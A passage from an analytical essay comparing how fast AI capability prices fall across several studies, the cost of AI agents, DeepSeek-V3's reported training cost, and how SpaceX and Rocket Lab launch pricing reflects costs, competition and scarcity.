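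Like Epoch AI, they found that prices fell fastest for the highest levels of performance. The price of reaching the highest band of GPQA Diamond scores fell about 31-fold a year, while the price of reaching the lowest band fell only 1.7-fold a year.

### The average price of everything on sale

Statistical agencies need an average price for a whole market to separate changes in prices from changes in output. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu 2026) builds an index of this kind from 21,024 posted token prices, covering 3,208 models and 86 providers.

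Agencies usually measure software prices by following each product's own price over time. By that method, AI prices fell 0.07 log points a year between January 2025 and July 2026, or about 7 percent a year. (A fall of r log points divides the price by e^r.) The method misses most of the progress because sellers usually release a better model at a similar price instead of cutting the price of an existing one. Gundlach and colleagues found only one price cut to an existing model among the proprietary models in their data.

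Zhu therefore estimated each model's capability from its scores on up to 64 benchmarks and fitted an equation of this form:

log(price) = α + β × capability + δ(month)

Here β measures how much price rises with capability, and δ is each month's price level after adjusting for capability. If the average price stays at $5 while the average model improves, δ falls. Measured by δ, prices fell by 0.51 log points a year, a factor of 1.67 (95 percent interval 1.1 to 2.4). Average posted prices did not fall, so the whole decline came from better models.

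Zhu's first version, from September 2026, estimated faster declines of 0.73 log points a year (a factor of 2.1) with the quality adjustment and 0.10 (a factor of 1.1) without it. That series ran one month longer, to August 2026, and Zhu took the August prices from live web pages but all the earlier ones from archived copies. The median price change was zero among the 203 models with prices in both July and August, so the apparent drop in August came from the change of source. That month accounted for roughly a third of the total decline in the first version.

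The choice of benchmarks makes a similarly large difference. Ten benchmarks link the early models to the recent ones. Zhu could test nine of them for signs that models from certain years scored better than their general ability would predict, which can happen when test questions leak into the training data (contamination). Six showed such signs, although other differences between the years might explain them. Dropping those six barely changed the ranking of the models (the old and new rankings had a correlation of 0.998), but in the first version it slowed the estimated price decline by 0.49 log points a year, or two-thirds.

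This can happen because the index depends on the distances between models as well as their order. Its quality adjustment is roughly the gain in capability multiplied by the price difference associated with each unit of capability. The models on sale improved by about 1.5 standard deviations with or without the six benchmarks. But without them, each standard deviation of capability was associated with only about half as large a difference in log price, which roughly halved the quality adjustment.

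In the November revision, the slowdown is 0.40 or 0.51 log points under two ways of allowing for errors in the capability scores. Under the method Zhu had chosen in advance, it is 0.17, which is too uncertain to distinguish from zero. Across all these choices, the estimated decline ranges from 1.4- to 2.4-fold a year, and even the highest estimate is well below those of the other two studies.

### Why the estimates are so far apart

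Zhu measured the price of tokens, whereas Epoch AI and Gundlach and colleagues measured the cost of running a whole test. This choice can make the estimated decline faster or slower. Epoch AI had earlier estimated from token prices that a given score was getting 9 to 900 times cheaper each year, but later acknowledged that this left out the extra tokens reasoning models use.

But newer models can also reach an old standard with fewer tokens. In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million tokens to score 27 percent on FrontierMath. By December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million when set to think briefly. Epoch AI estimates that the cost of reaching that score fell only about threefold, which means the price per token nearly tripled. A token price index would show a price increase, even though the same score cost less, unless its quality adjustment made up the difference.

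Most of the gap probably comes from which models each study counts. Suppose ten models offer the same performance for $10 and an eleventh arrives at $1. The lowest price has fallen by 90 percent, but the geometric average, which an equation in logs produces, has fallen by only 19 percent. That average will include the ten expensive models until their sellers withdraw them or cut their prices, even if they have no customers left.

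The data support this explanation. When Gundlach and colleagues included all models instead of only the best-value ones, their estimates of the price decline fell from 5.3-fold to 3.8-fold on GPQA Diamond and from 11.7-fold to 7.0-fold on mathematics. Zhu weighted the prices of 56 models in 2025 by how many tokens customers used, which raised the estimated decline for those models from 1.94 to 3.07 log points a year, or from 7-fold to 22-fold. This estimate covers few models and uses a different method from the main index, but it suggests that buyers have been moving to the models whose quality-adjusted prices fall fastest.

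The periods also differ. Epoch AI's data start in 2023 and include the sharp drops of mid-2026. In Zhu's index, two of the 18 monthly changes account for half the decline, and prices did not fall in the index's last seven months.

| Study | What it prices | Period | Change per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roodman and Bye | Cheapest way to reach a score | 2023–2026 | 13-fold fall |
| Gundlach and colleagues | A given score, best-value models | April 2024 to November 2025 | 5- to 10-fold fall |
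| Gundlach and colleagues | A given score, all models | April 2024 to November 2025 | 1.6- to 7-fold fall |
| Zhu | Tokens, adjusted for quality | January 2025 to July 2026 | 1.7-fold fall |
| Zhu | Tokens from the same model | January 2025 to July 2026 | 1.07-fold fall |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Running the top-scoring model | Up to November 2025 | 3- to 18-fold rise |

### When tokens get ten times cheaper

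An invented example shows how much these measures can differ even for a single buyer. An old model costs $10 per million tokens, uses 2,000 tokens per question and gets 40 percent of questions right. Its replacement costs $1 per million tokens, uses 40,000 tokens per question and gets 90 percent right.

The change in cost between the two models depends on what is measured. The price per token has fallen tenfold, but the cost of a question has doubled from 2 cents to 4. The cost of a correct answer has fallen slightly, from 5 cents to 4.4. If the buyer was happy with the old standard and the new model can match it using 3,000 tokens per question, the cost of a question falls nearly sevenfold, from 2 cents to 0.3.

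Data on the cost of completed work are poor. In September Zhu reported that the price per completed task had stopped falling, but withdrew that result in the November revision. Three versions of the calculation gave a rise of 0.31 log points a year, a rise of 0.79 and a fall of 0.48, and in each case the true figure could be zero. The main obstacle was that the source of the token counts had measured them only once, in July or August 2026, so Zhu had to assume that each model had used the same number of tokens in every earlier month.

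### Are agents becoming more expensive?

Agents can use far more tokens than a model answering an exam question. In December 2025, the philosopher Toby Ord argued in *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* that agents' costs may be rising fast enough to make progress look more useful than it is.

Ord started from work by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. METR estimates each model's "time horizon", the length of software task that the model has a 50% chance of completing, measured by how long the task takes a human. Horizons have grown exponentially, but METR tries to find a model's best performance and doesn't limit spending much. Ord therefore calculated an hourly cost by dividing the cost of a task at the model's horizon by the length of the horizon. The hourly cost stays the same if horizons and costs per task both triple in a year, but if costs grow faster than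 horizons, the best agents become less competitive with people even as they take on longer tasks.

Ord read costs off a METR chart and found that the models' lowest hourly rates ranged from 40 cents for Grok 4 to $40 for o3, compared with $120 for a human engineer. The rates were much higher near the limit of what each model could do. Grok 4 cost $13 an hour, GPT-5 about $120 on two-hour tasks, and o3 $350 on tasks of an hour and a half. Models that could complete longer tasks also tended to cost more per hour.

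Ord called this moderate evidence and listed several weaknesses. The chart covered only a few models, and he had not plotted hourly cost against release date. METR also seemed to have estimated the costs of newer OpenAI models from those of an older one, o1, so the figures for o3 and GPT-5, which account for much of the apparent rise, might be several times too high.

The method may also exaggerate hourly costs, because the chart shows METR's spending limit for each task, and most tasks may cost less than that. An agent might usually spend $2 on a two-hour task but need $30 to finish some eight-hour ones. Finishing those long tasks raises its estimated horizon, so it might need a $30 limit to reach a horizon of two hours. Dividing $30 by two hours gives $15 an hour, although the agent usually spends $1 an hour on two-hour tasks.

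Epoch AI replied in February 2026 to this essay and a related one by Ord. It accepted that new abilities can be expensive at first but doubted that they stay expensive. Ord's comparison included only models that were among the best available at release, so it couldn't show how the cost of an ability changed afterwards. Epoch AI roughly estimated that this cost was falling 5- to 10-fold a year. A task that costs $50,000 when an agent first manages it might cost $5,000 a year later and $500 the year after that.

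If so, Ord's figures imply fairly short delays. An agent that costs $350 an hour has to become 2.9 times cheaper to match the human engineer, which takes about eight months if costs fall 5-fold a year and five months if they fall 13-fold. But if hourly costs at the frontier keep rising, the delay will be longer for each new generation.

These calculations hold only if agents' work gets cheaper as quickly as exam answers do. Epoch AI warned that small models trained to imitate larger ones do particularly well on benchmarks but tend to be less reliable elsewhere. There may also be a size below which a model can't be a good general agent, however well its developer trains it.

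One reader of Roodman and Bye raised a related objection, that open-ended work also involves failed attempts, automated checks and a person who approves the result. Suppose a job costs $5 in tokens and $5 in human checking. If the token bill falls 13-fold, the total falls from $10 to $5.38, which is less than twofold. Further cuts in token prices would save little unless the checking got cheaper too.

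Gundlach and colleagues found evidence supporting Ord's view for exam questions. Among the best-value models, GPQA Diamond scores improved only about half as fast when the researchers held the cost of running the test fixed. The rest of the improvement coincided with higher spending. Higher spending mattered much less on the software and mathematics tests.

### Choosing a measure

The lowest cost of reaching a given level of performance is the best guide to when an existing ability will be cheap enough for everyday use, and forecasts should assume this cost falls faster for new abilities than for old ones. That measure would badly mislead a company that always buys the best model, because its bill depends on the cost of running frontier models, which has been rising. A business that has built its product around one model and can't easily switch should expect its token price to stay about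 the same. Zhu's quality-adjusted index is meant for economists estimating how much AI output a given amount of revenue represents, and they should use its whole range, 1.4- to 2.4-fold. Forecasts about replacing human labour need the cost of finished, checked work, which nobody has yet measured reliably over time.

Launch forecasts have a similar problem with price per kilogram. Falcon 9's $2,720 per kilogram applies only to a customer who fills the rocket. Someone who buys the same $62 million launch for a 5,000 kg satellite pays $12,400 per kilogram. A rocket that carried 100,000 kg at half Falcon 9's advertised price per kilogram would cost $136 million a launch. If the satellite's owner couldn't share that launch, putting the satellite in orbit would cost more than twice as much as on Falcon 9.

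Small satellite operators can avoid much of this problem by sharing a launch, and AI buyers can avoid it even more easily because they pay only for the tokens they use. But a satellite operator knows the satellite's mass before signing a contract, while people who give an agent a new kind of task often don't know how many tokens it needs until they get the bill.

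## Was DeepSeek a surprise entrant like SpaceX?

Like SpaceX, DeepSeek was an entrant that few forecasters expected, but its costs were less of a break with the past and its lead was much shorter. The Chinese company, which the hedge fund High-Flyer had spun off in 2023, released a model called V3 in December 2024 and reported that training it had cost about $5.6 million. V3 came close to the leading American models on many tests. Few people outside the field had heard of DeepSeek, and many concluded that an outsider had transformed the economics of AI, much as SpaceX had done with rockets.

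### What the $5.6 million covered

The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) shows the calculation. DeepSeek used 2,048 H800s, chips that Nvidia had modified to comply with American export rules. Each trillion tokens of training text took 3.7 days, or about 180,000 chip-hours, so the full 14.8 trillion took 2.664 million chip-hours. Extending the model to longer documents took another 119,000, and the final tuning took 5,000.

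(2,664,000 + 119,000 + 5,000) chip-hours × $2 = $5,576,000

The $2 per GPU-hour is an assumed rental price. DeepSeek mostly runs its own data centres, so nobody paid that total. At $1.50 to $3 per GPU-hour, the run would have cost $4.2 million to $8.4 million.

DeepSeek said that the figure left out earlier research and experiments. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) estimated that final runs made up 9.6 percent of OpenAI's research compute spending in 2024, and 12.3 percent at Z.ai and 22.6 percent at MiniMax, both Chinese developers. If those shares apply to V3, its total research compute cost $25 million to $58 million, excluding salaries.

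Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek Debates*, compared taking the $6 million headline figure as the full cost to mistaking one line in a parts list for the price of the product. They estimated that DeepSeek's servers cost about $1.6 billion, plus $944 million to operate. But DeepSeek shared those servers with High-Flyer, and the two firms also used them for trading and serving customers, so most of that money was not spent on V3.

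The critics may have overcorrected. In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, Amodei argued that DeepSeek's total spending was "not vastly different" from that of American labs, relying on an unconfirmed report that DeepSeek had 50,000 advanced chips. According to 张's *报道：DeepSeek前七个月营收4.75亿元、同比增长10倍，API毛利率达82.9%*, The Information later reported that DeepSeek spent about 1.2 billion yuan (roughly $170 million) on AI infrastructure in 2025. That is about a hundredth of OpenAI's compute spending that year. DeepSeek's figure may omit chips bought earlier, but adding a fifth of the $1.6 billion would raise it to only about a thirty-fifth of OpenAI's. Amodei did expect the gap to widen after he wrote.

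Investors didn't react until a month after DeepSeek released V3. On 20 January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model built on V3, and a week later Nvidia's shares fell nearly 17 percent. Nvidia lost $589 billion in value, the largest one-day loss for any company, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia loses $589 billion in market cap*. Investors worried that AI companies might not need all the chips they were buying.

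### How DeepSeek got by with less compute

V3 is a "mixture of experts". Most of its 671 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) sit in small sub-networks called experts. In most layers, each token passes through only 8 of 256 experts, plus one that every token uses, so only 37 billion parameters are active at a time. Training takes about six operations per active parameter per token:

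6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP

The training run would have needed 18 times as much compute if every parameter had been active for every token. That figure exaggerates the saving, because a model that used all its parameters for every token could be smaller and still perform as well.

DeepSeek also did most of the arithmetic with 8-bit numbers instead of the usual 16-bit ones, which in theory doubles the speed. Numbers this short cover a narrow range, so one unusually large value can ruin the precision of the others that share its scale. DeepSeek therefore scaled the numbers in small groups and added up partial results at higher precision. In two smaller test runs, the training error stayed within 0.25 percent of the 16-bit result. Patel and colleagues noted that leading American labs had already been training in 8-bit for some time.

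Moving data between chips was harder. According to *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (2025), Nvidia had cut the speed of the links between H800s in the same server from 900 to 400 gigabytes a second to comply with the export rules. A mixture of experts needs fast links because the experts sit on different chips. Each token needs several transfers, and according to Epoch AI's *What went into training DeepSeek R1*, without special measures one of these could have taken more than 11 days across all the training tokens over the network between servers. Together, the transfers could have taken longer than the 55-day run. DeepSeek sent each token to at most four servers and scheduled the transfers while the chips were calculating.

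Even so, the chips averaged only about 23 percent of their maximum speed. Dividing the compute by the reported cost gives about 6 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per dollar, less than the 10¹⁸ that xAI got for Grok 4 seven months later. So DeepSeek saved money by using less compute, not by getting it especially cheaply. The amount of compute needed was also what Cotra's forecast got most wrong.

### Is the figure believable?

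Nobody has audited DeepSeek's costs, but the company published V3's weights, so anyone can confirm the model's size and check whether the rest of the calculation is plausible. Epoch AI found no evidence of under-reporting and thought the chip-hours were, if anything, high for such a model. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) used standard formulas to predict about 2.5 million chip-hours, close to the 2.8 million DeepSeek reported. The number of training tokens is harder to confirm, as Amodei pointed out, and the cost depends directly on it.

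Epoch AI overestimated the cost of turning V3 into R1. It guessed about $1 million of chip time, but DeepSeek later reported $294,000 in a paper in *Nature*, according to ITPro's *DeepSeek’s R1 model training costs pour cold water*. The lower figure doesn't refute Amodei's 2024 projection that a model could eventually cost $100 billion, because he was forecasting the most expensive models, and the $294,000 paid only for the last stage of a model that was catching up. ITPro nevertheless concluded that the projection "appear[s] to have been completely shot down".

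### Ahead of the trend or on it?

The case that V3 broke the trend rests mostly on a comparison with Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta had released five months earlier. The programmer Simon Willison noted that Meta had used 30.8 million chip-hours, 11 times as many as DeepSeek, for a model that performed no better. He also quoted the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, who wrote that this level of capability was "supposed to require" clusters of around 16,000 chips.

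Amodei compared V3 with his own company's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which had cost "a few $10M's" to train. He guessed that the cost of a given ability was falling about fourfold a year, so a model as good as Sonnet should by then have cost a third or a quarter as much. He also judged V3 worse than Sonnet, by enough to account for another factor of two in cost. He concluded that it would be "totally normal" for V3 to cost an eighth as much as Sonnet to train.

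Recent estimates put the decline at three- to fourfold a year, which gives a benchmark for both comparisons. Over five months, that rate would give a 1.6- to 1.8-fold saving. V3's saving over Llama was 11-fold, about six times the saving expected from the trend.

If Sonnet cost $30 million, it cost 5.4 times as much as V3. Amodei put the gap between the models at 7 to 10 months. At the same rates, costs would fall 1.9- to 3.2-fold in that time, or 3.8- to 6.3-fold with his allowance for quality. V3 is on the trend with that allowance and beats it by a factor of roughly 2 to 3 without it. Amodei had reasons to play V3 down, because his company competes with DeepSeek and he was arguing for tighter export controls. He is also the only source for both the allowance and the vague figure for Sonnet's cost.

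The trend itself is also somewhat disputed. *Catch-up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year* suggests that the compute needed to reproduce an existing ability might fall 60-fold a year. At that rate, five months would give a 5.5-fold saving, and V3's saving even relative to Llama would be only twice that.

Amodei's account is probably more accurate about costs at the leading labs, but outsiders had good reason to be surprised. Meta had published its chip-hours, while Anthropic and OpenAI kept theirs secret. Llama also used every parameter for every token, so it was an inefficient model to judge the field by. Forecasters relying on public data therefore had a blind spot similar to the one in NASA's cost model.

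Both sides agree that DeepSeek was a surprising company to achieve the savings. Amodei wrote that a Chinese company had never before been the first to demonstrate the expected savings. Cotra and the superforecasters had tried to predict the largest training run, so no one could have learned from their forecasts that an unfamiliar company would do a cheap one.

### How it compares with Falcon 9

| | Falcon 9 | DeepSeek-V3 |
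|---|---|---|
| Missing from forecasters' evidence | Commercial rocket projects | Closed labs' training costs, Chinese developers near the frontier |
| What the reported cost covers | Developing the whole rocket | One training run |
| Who checked it | NASA verified it | Outsiders found it plausible |
| Gap from expectations | 4.3 times below NASA's commercial estimate | 11 times below Llama, about 5 times below Sonnet |
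| Rivals' response | Still developing reusable hardware ten years after SpaceX's first landing | Similar or lower prices within months |

The second row shows the largest difference. SpaceX's $390 million included the failures and learning on Falcon 1, so the equivalent figure for DeepSeek would include the experiments behind V3. Using the estimate of $25 million to $58 million instead of $6 million narrows the gap from the billions popularly expected, but much of it remains.

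DeepSeek's lead in price was brief, if it existed at all. R1 cost $2.20 per million output tokens, against $60 for OpenAI's o1. Epoch AI attributed most of that 27-fold difference to OpenAI's markup, not to a more efficient model. Patel and colleagues pointed out that Google had released a cheaper reasoning model a month before R1, which got much less attention. They expected Western labs to copy DeepSeek's improvements almost immediately. By September 2026, price cuts by OpenAI, Alibaba and others had eroded DeepSeek's advantage, according to 黄 (2026) in *冲刺IPO的DeepSeek并不缺钱*.

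DeepSeek was easier to copy than SpaceX because it gave away its model and described its methods in detail. A rival could use those methods in its next training run, whereas a company that wanted to copy Falcon 9 had to design a new rocket, build a factory and learn to land boosters.

### Chinese models in late 2026

Amodei also predicted in an interview with ChinaTalk that several companies would soon produce models of V3's quality very cheaply. In November 2025 CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, found that the most capable Chinese model came from Moonshot AI rather than DeepSeek.

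These models are still behind the American ones. Epoch AI put DeepSeek about six months behind in January 2025, and CAISI put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind in 2026 (Digital Watch, *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*). V4 looked roughly level with the frontier on the tests DeepSeek chose to publish but fell behind on others, including ones CAISI had committed to before seeing the results.

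How cheap the Chinese models are depends on what they are compared with. AsiaOne's *DeepSeek's new AI model is by far the cheapest of well-known models* (2026) reported that the smaller V4-Flash cost less than a hundredth as much to run on benchmark tests as Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, a far more capable model. CAISI compared V4 Pro with GPT-5.4 mini, an American model of similar ability, and found that V4 Pro was cheaper on five of seven tests, with results ranging from 53 percent cheaper to 41 percent more expensive.

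In August 2026, DeepSeek raised V4-Pro's price per million output tokens from $0.87 to $3.96 at peak hours and $1.98 at other times. Moonshot charged $15 for Kimi K3, and Anthropic charged $25 for Claude Opus 5. In September, DeepSeek released V4.1-Flash at $0.60 off-peak and $1.20 at peak (Franzen, 2026, *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash debuts*). In early 2025, Epoch AI and Patel and colleagues had suspected that DeepSeek was selling at close to cost. That no longer seems true, since its gross margin on sales to developers was 82.9 percent in the first seven months of 2026.

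Staying near the frontier has also become expensive. DeepSeek spent about 11 billion yuan ($1.6 billion) on infrastructure in those seven months, roughly 16 times its monthly rate in 2025. Its revenue over the same period was about $71 million, according to The Information's *DeepSeek’s Revenue Reaches $70 Million as of July, Tenfold Jump from 2025*.

DeepSeek reportedly plans to start training its next leading model on Huawei's Ascend 950DT chips as early as the end of 2026. 虎嗅's *政策、竞争两头夹击，国模未来看昇腾？* (2026) describes Chinese chips as good enough for inference but unproven for frontier training, where thousands of them must exchange data quickly and recover from faults. According to the article, the full results probably won't be visible before 2028. If the plan works, a forecast based on Nvidia's prices could miss another cheap producer.

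### Allowing for entrants nobody has named

Forecasts of the lowest cost tend to be too high when they cover only familiar companies. Suppose developers' costs vary around the trend with a standard deviation of a factor of two. The cheapest of 5 developers will typically be a factor of 2.2 below the trend, and the cheapest of 20 a factor of about 3.7 below. A forecaster who knows of only 5 of the 20 developers will therefore predict a lowest cost that is too high by a factor of about 1.6, even if none of the other 15 does anything unusual.

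Forecasts need a separate allowance for an entrant that works differently. Suppose a forecaster is 90 percent confident that the cheapest training run to reach a given standard next year will cost $20 million to $80 million, with a central estimate of $40 million. Suppose there is also a 20 percent chance that an unknown company does it for about a fifth as much, with the same relative uncertainty. The combined 90 percent range is about $6 million to $76 million, and the median falls to $35 million. The low end drops by more than a factor of three, while the high end barely moves. Doubling the width of the original range in both directions would miss this asymmetry.

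The 20 percent is hard to estimate. Of the five American launch programmes from the Shuttle to Falcon 9, only Falcon 9 made launches several times cheaper. That rate of one in five comes from a tiny sample and is per programme, not per year. But it includes the failures, which a forecaster who remembers only SpaceX and DeepSeek would leave out.

Forecasters can also look for entrants before they become famous. High-Flyer bought 10,000 Nvidia chips in 2021, and in May 2024 DeepSeek published V2, which used the memory-saving method that later made V3 cheap to run. Watching only the owners of the largest clusters would be a mistake. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) examined 36 innovations used in Llama 3 and V3 and concluded that even strict limits on compute probably wouldn't slow such advances dramatically.

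Forecasts of the lowest cost of reaching a given standard should include this allowance. It would have made a forecast of the largest training run's cost less accurate, since Grok 4's run cost about 88 times DeepSeek's reported figure.

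## When a technology gets cheaper to provide, do buyers pay less?

A company that finds a cheaper way to make something doesn't have to pass the saving on. It only has to undercut its rivals, and it can keep the rest. SpaceX has raised its advertised prices even though it now mostly flies reused boosters. In 2025 it used previously flown boosters for 157 of its 165 Falcon launches, according to its *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), whereas a decade earlier it had never reused one.

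### What SpaceX charges and what it spends

*The Launch-Price Paradox* (Nexithon Technologies, 2026) gives SpaceX's list prices over time, including the rate for small satellites that share a rocket. *'There's tremendous demand'* (Wall, 2026) gives the latest price of a whole Falcon 9 launch.

| Year | Falcon 9 list price | Per kg at full capacity | Small-satellite rate per kg |
|---|---|---|---|
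| 2019 | | | $5,000 |
| 2020 | $62 million | $2,720 | |
| 2023 | | | $5,500 |
| 2025 | $69.85 million | $3,175 | $6,500 |
| 2026 | $74 million | $3,360 | $7,000 |
| 2027 | | | $7,500 |

The price per kilogram rose faster than the price of the rocket because SpaceX lowered its stated maximum payload from 22,800 to 22,000 kg in 2023. US consumer prices rose about 24 percent between 2020 and May 2025, so the list price of a Falcon 9 fell about 9 percent in real terms. The small-satellite rate rose slightly faster than inflation. Buyers have therefore paid roughly constant real prices during years when reuse should have been making launches cheaper for SpaceX.

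SpaceX doesn't disclose what a Falcon 9 launch costs it, so it is uncertain how much cheaper launches have become to provide. *SpaceX IPO* (Kasaboski, Baugh and Taylor, 2026) noted that the company's filing left questions about its cost structure unresolved. The filing does say, citing NASA, that Falcon 9 reduced launch "cost" to about $2,700 per kilogram in 2010. But that figure, which Jones calculated, was an advertised price for the much more powerful 2018 version of the rocket.

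Live in the Future quotes two outside estimates of Falcon 9's marginal cost, $15 million and $28 million. If they are about right, the current list price is 2.6 to 4.9 times the cost of one more launch. The difference also has to help pay for factories, launch pads and staff, so it isn't all profit.

According to the filing, SpaceX's Space segment, which covers customer launches and related work, had revenue of $4,086 million in 2025 and an operating loss of $657 million. That loss includes $3,004 million spent on research and development for Starship. Without that spending, the segment would have made an operating profit of $2,347 million, or 57 percent of revenue. Its other costs were about $1,739 million. Across 43 customer launches, that is roughly $40 million in costs per launch, compared with $95 million in revenue.

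The $40 million could be too high as an average cost per launch because it includes other work, such as flying Dragon capsules to the space station. But it could also be too low, because SpaceX charges the cost of launching Starlink satellites to its Connectivity segment, which may therefore carry some of the shared fixed costs.

Customers' money covered more than three-quarters of the cost of Starship research, so much of the savings SpaceX didn't pass on went into its next rocket. SpaceX also benefits from cheap launches because it is their biggest user. Only 312 of the 2,213 tonnes it put into orbit in 2025 belonged to customers. Starlink subscribers may have received some of the savings, since average monthly revenue per subscriber fell from $91 in 2024 to $81 in 2025. But SpaceX attributes the fall mainly to international expansion and cheaper plans, and its Connectivity business still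 kept 39 percent of its revenue as operating profit.

### What NASA has paid

List prices can mislead because many customers need extra services. NASA analyst Moon Kim instead used the agency's internal cost records in *Counting Stars and Costs* (2024), published in full in the journal *Acta Astronautica* in 2025. The sample was 88 uncrewed missions launched between 1996 and 2024 on nine types of rocket, according to Space Insider's *Study Finds NASA Launch Costs Are Rising, Defying Market Assumptions*. Kim left out Shuttle flights, adjusted for inflation and divided each launch's cost by the mass launched.

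The price per kilogram rose by an average of 2.82 percent a year, which compounds to a factor of about 2.2 over 28 years. A second version of the analysis allowed the trend to change when SpaceX entered in 2016, but found no significant change. NASA's own overheads don't seem to be the reason for the increase, because payments to launch companies alone rose faster, by 4 percent a year.

The average price was $152,000 per kilogram, about fifty times Falcon 9's list price per kilogram. NASA's science missions often need a whole rocket for a fairly light spacecraft, along with extra testing and safety work. If NASA had started building lighter probes, the price per kilogram would have risen even with launch prices unchanged. Kim adjusted for differences between missions, which should reduce this problem but may not remove it.

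The finding about 2016 is also weaker than it sounds. If the missions were spread evenly over the period, only about 27 flew from 2016 onwards. An analysis of so few missions could easily miss a moderate fall in prices, especially when they differ so much.

Kim couldn't tell whether launch companies' costs had risen or the companies had kept their savings, but there are good reasons to suspect they kept them. NASA can't easily wait for a better offer, because its scientific goals determine when many of its missions fly. It also had few companies to choose from, with only four active American launch companies in 2024. Space Explored's *SpaceX's market dominance has failed to save NASA money* (2025) reported that only SpaceX had recently been able to bid for the agency's biggest missions. The older rockets of SpaceX's main rival, ULA, were retired or fully booked, and ULA's new rocket, Vulcan,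 was late.

By contrast, the cost of cargo flights to the space station fell by 1.9 percent a year from 2012 to 2022. Kim attributes this to routine missions with standard payloads. A customer who buys the same thing repeatedly can compare offers more easily than one who orders something different each time.

### A model of experience and market power

Su, Yang and Sweeting (2026), in *Competition, Procurement and Learning-by-Doing in the Space Launch Industry*, modelled how launch companies set prices when experience makes their rockets cheaper. In the model, the US government has 20 opportunities a year to buy a launch. Each time, the companies submit bids, and the government either chooses a rocket or doesn't launch. The cost of a launch is

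cost = A × (experience)^(−0.234) × random variation

where A differs between types of rocket. Doubling experience cuts the cost by 15 percent. This resembles Wright's law, except that companies also forget. A rocket that wins no launches loses about half its experience in a year.

Experience makes rockets more reliable as well as cheaper. Su and colleagues estimate that a doubling of experience is worth about $25 million per launch to the government, whose satellites often cost far more than the rocket. An experienced company can therefore charge more even as its costs fall.

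Each company bids as high as it can without losing too many launches to its rival or to the government's option of not launching. In the model, Falcon 9's average price for 2017 to 2023 was $3,410 per kilogram of capacity, in 2010 dollars, with a margin of 77 percent, so its cost was about $780. ULA's older rockets had a price of $9,370 and a cost of about $7,400. SpaceX's costs were about a ninth of ULA's, but its prices were more than a third of ULA's, because it only had to bid low enough to win.

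Su and colleagues then simulated what would have happened if Vulcan had replaced ULA's older rockets in 2017, assuming it cost as little as Falcon 9 at the same level of experience. Falcon 9's average price fell by about half, to $1,740 per kilogram. But in the model the government prefers ULA's rockets to SpaceX rockets with the same level of experience, so it bought four-fifths of its launches from ULA, at $4,480 per kilogram and a margin of 79 percent. The average price, weighted by the number of launches, fell by only 24 percent. A second low-cost producer lowers the prices buyers pay by less if they don't see the two products as interchangeable.

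The government's purchasing rules also affect the price. A government that values a supplier's future experience has a reason to buy even when the price is high, and a monopolist can take advantage of this. In simulations with ULA as the only seller, the price in 2016 was 11 percent lower when the government committed to judging each launch only on its immediate value. With two competing sellers, the same commitment led the government to buy so few launches that neither company gained experience, and purchases in 2016 fell from 3.8 launches to 0.1.

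These margins are estimates, because Su and colleagues had data on prices but not costs. They took the 15 percent figure from NASA's estimates for aerospace and inferred the remaining costs from the prices companies charged. A version of the model in which experience didn't affect costs fitted the data about as well. Still, the model's estimate of Falcon 9's cost for a standard 15-tonne mission, about $17 million in 2025 dollars, is within the range of the outside estimates.

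There is also direct evidence that competition mattered. SpaceX won its first Air Force satellite contract by bidding 40 percent less than ULA, which then cut its own prices by as much as a third. ULA's costs can't have fallen that quickly, so it had probably been charging more than it needed to.

SpaceX is now dominant too, though its best-known statistic overstates this. The company says it has launched more than 80 percent of the world's mass to orbit each year since 2023, but most of that was its own satellites. If the 2,213 tonnes it launched in 2025 were more than 80 percent of the total, everyone else launched less than 553 tonnes. SpaceX's share of the mass launched for other organisations was therefore at least 36 percent. Its share of the customers it can compete for is higher, because governments rarely use foreign rockets.

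### A price rise for a rocket that has never flown

The model leaves out shortages because it assumes companies can always supply another rocket. In November 2026 Rocket Lab, an American launch company, announced that it had raised the base price of its Neutron rocket from $55 million to $70 million. Neutron has not flown yet, and its first launch has slipped from 2024 to 2027. Rocket Lab has sold the first 16 flights, and new customers will have to wait until the 2030s.

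Rocket Lab's founder, Peter Beck, told investors that "launch is extremely constrained" and that the company had chosen not to offer early discounts. Delays may also have raised Neutron's costs, but Beck attributed the price to demand. SpaceX plans to retire Falcon 9 around 2028. Gorman (2026) reported in *Rocket Lab Ups Neutron Launch Price Ahead of ‘27 Debut* that SpaceX is also ending its shared launches for small satellites. Buyers are bidding for places on other rockets while Starship is still unproven as a replacement for Falcon 9.

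Neutron costs $70 million for 13,000 kg, or about $5,400 per kilogram, well above Falcon 9's per-kilogram list price. High prices should eventually attract more supply, and two satellite companies, AST SpaceMobile and Cowboy Space, have responded by developing their own rockets. But a new rocket takes years to build, as Neutron's delays show, so a shortage can keep prices high for a long time.

### One fall in cost, four different prices

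The price of anything is its cost multiplied by a markup, so

fall in price = fall in cost × (old markup ÷ new markup)

Suppose a service costs $10 to provide and sells for $12, a markup of 1.2. Two years later the cost has fallen to $4 (these numbers are invented). The new price depends on the market:

| What sets the new price | Price | Markup | Change in price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rivals have the same costs | $4.80 | 1.2 | 2.5-fold fall |
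| Investors cover a loss | $3 | 0.75 | 4-fold fall |
| The only rival charges slightly over $9 | $9 | 2.25 | 1.3-fold fall |
| Buyers outbid each other for scarce capacity | $14 | 3.5 | 1.2-fold rise |

Someone who saw only the prices might conclude that the technology had improved fourfold in the second case and got worse in the fourth. If the investors then stopped paying, the price would have to rise by 60 percent, from $3 to $4.80, to restore the old markup. Falcon 9 resembles the third case and Neutron the fourth. All four cases seem to occur in AI, at different stages between the chip factory and the customer.

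### Who keeps the savings in AI?

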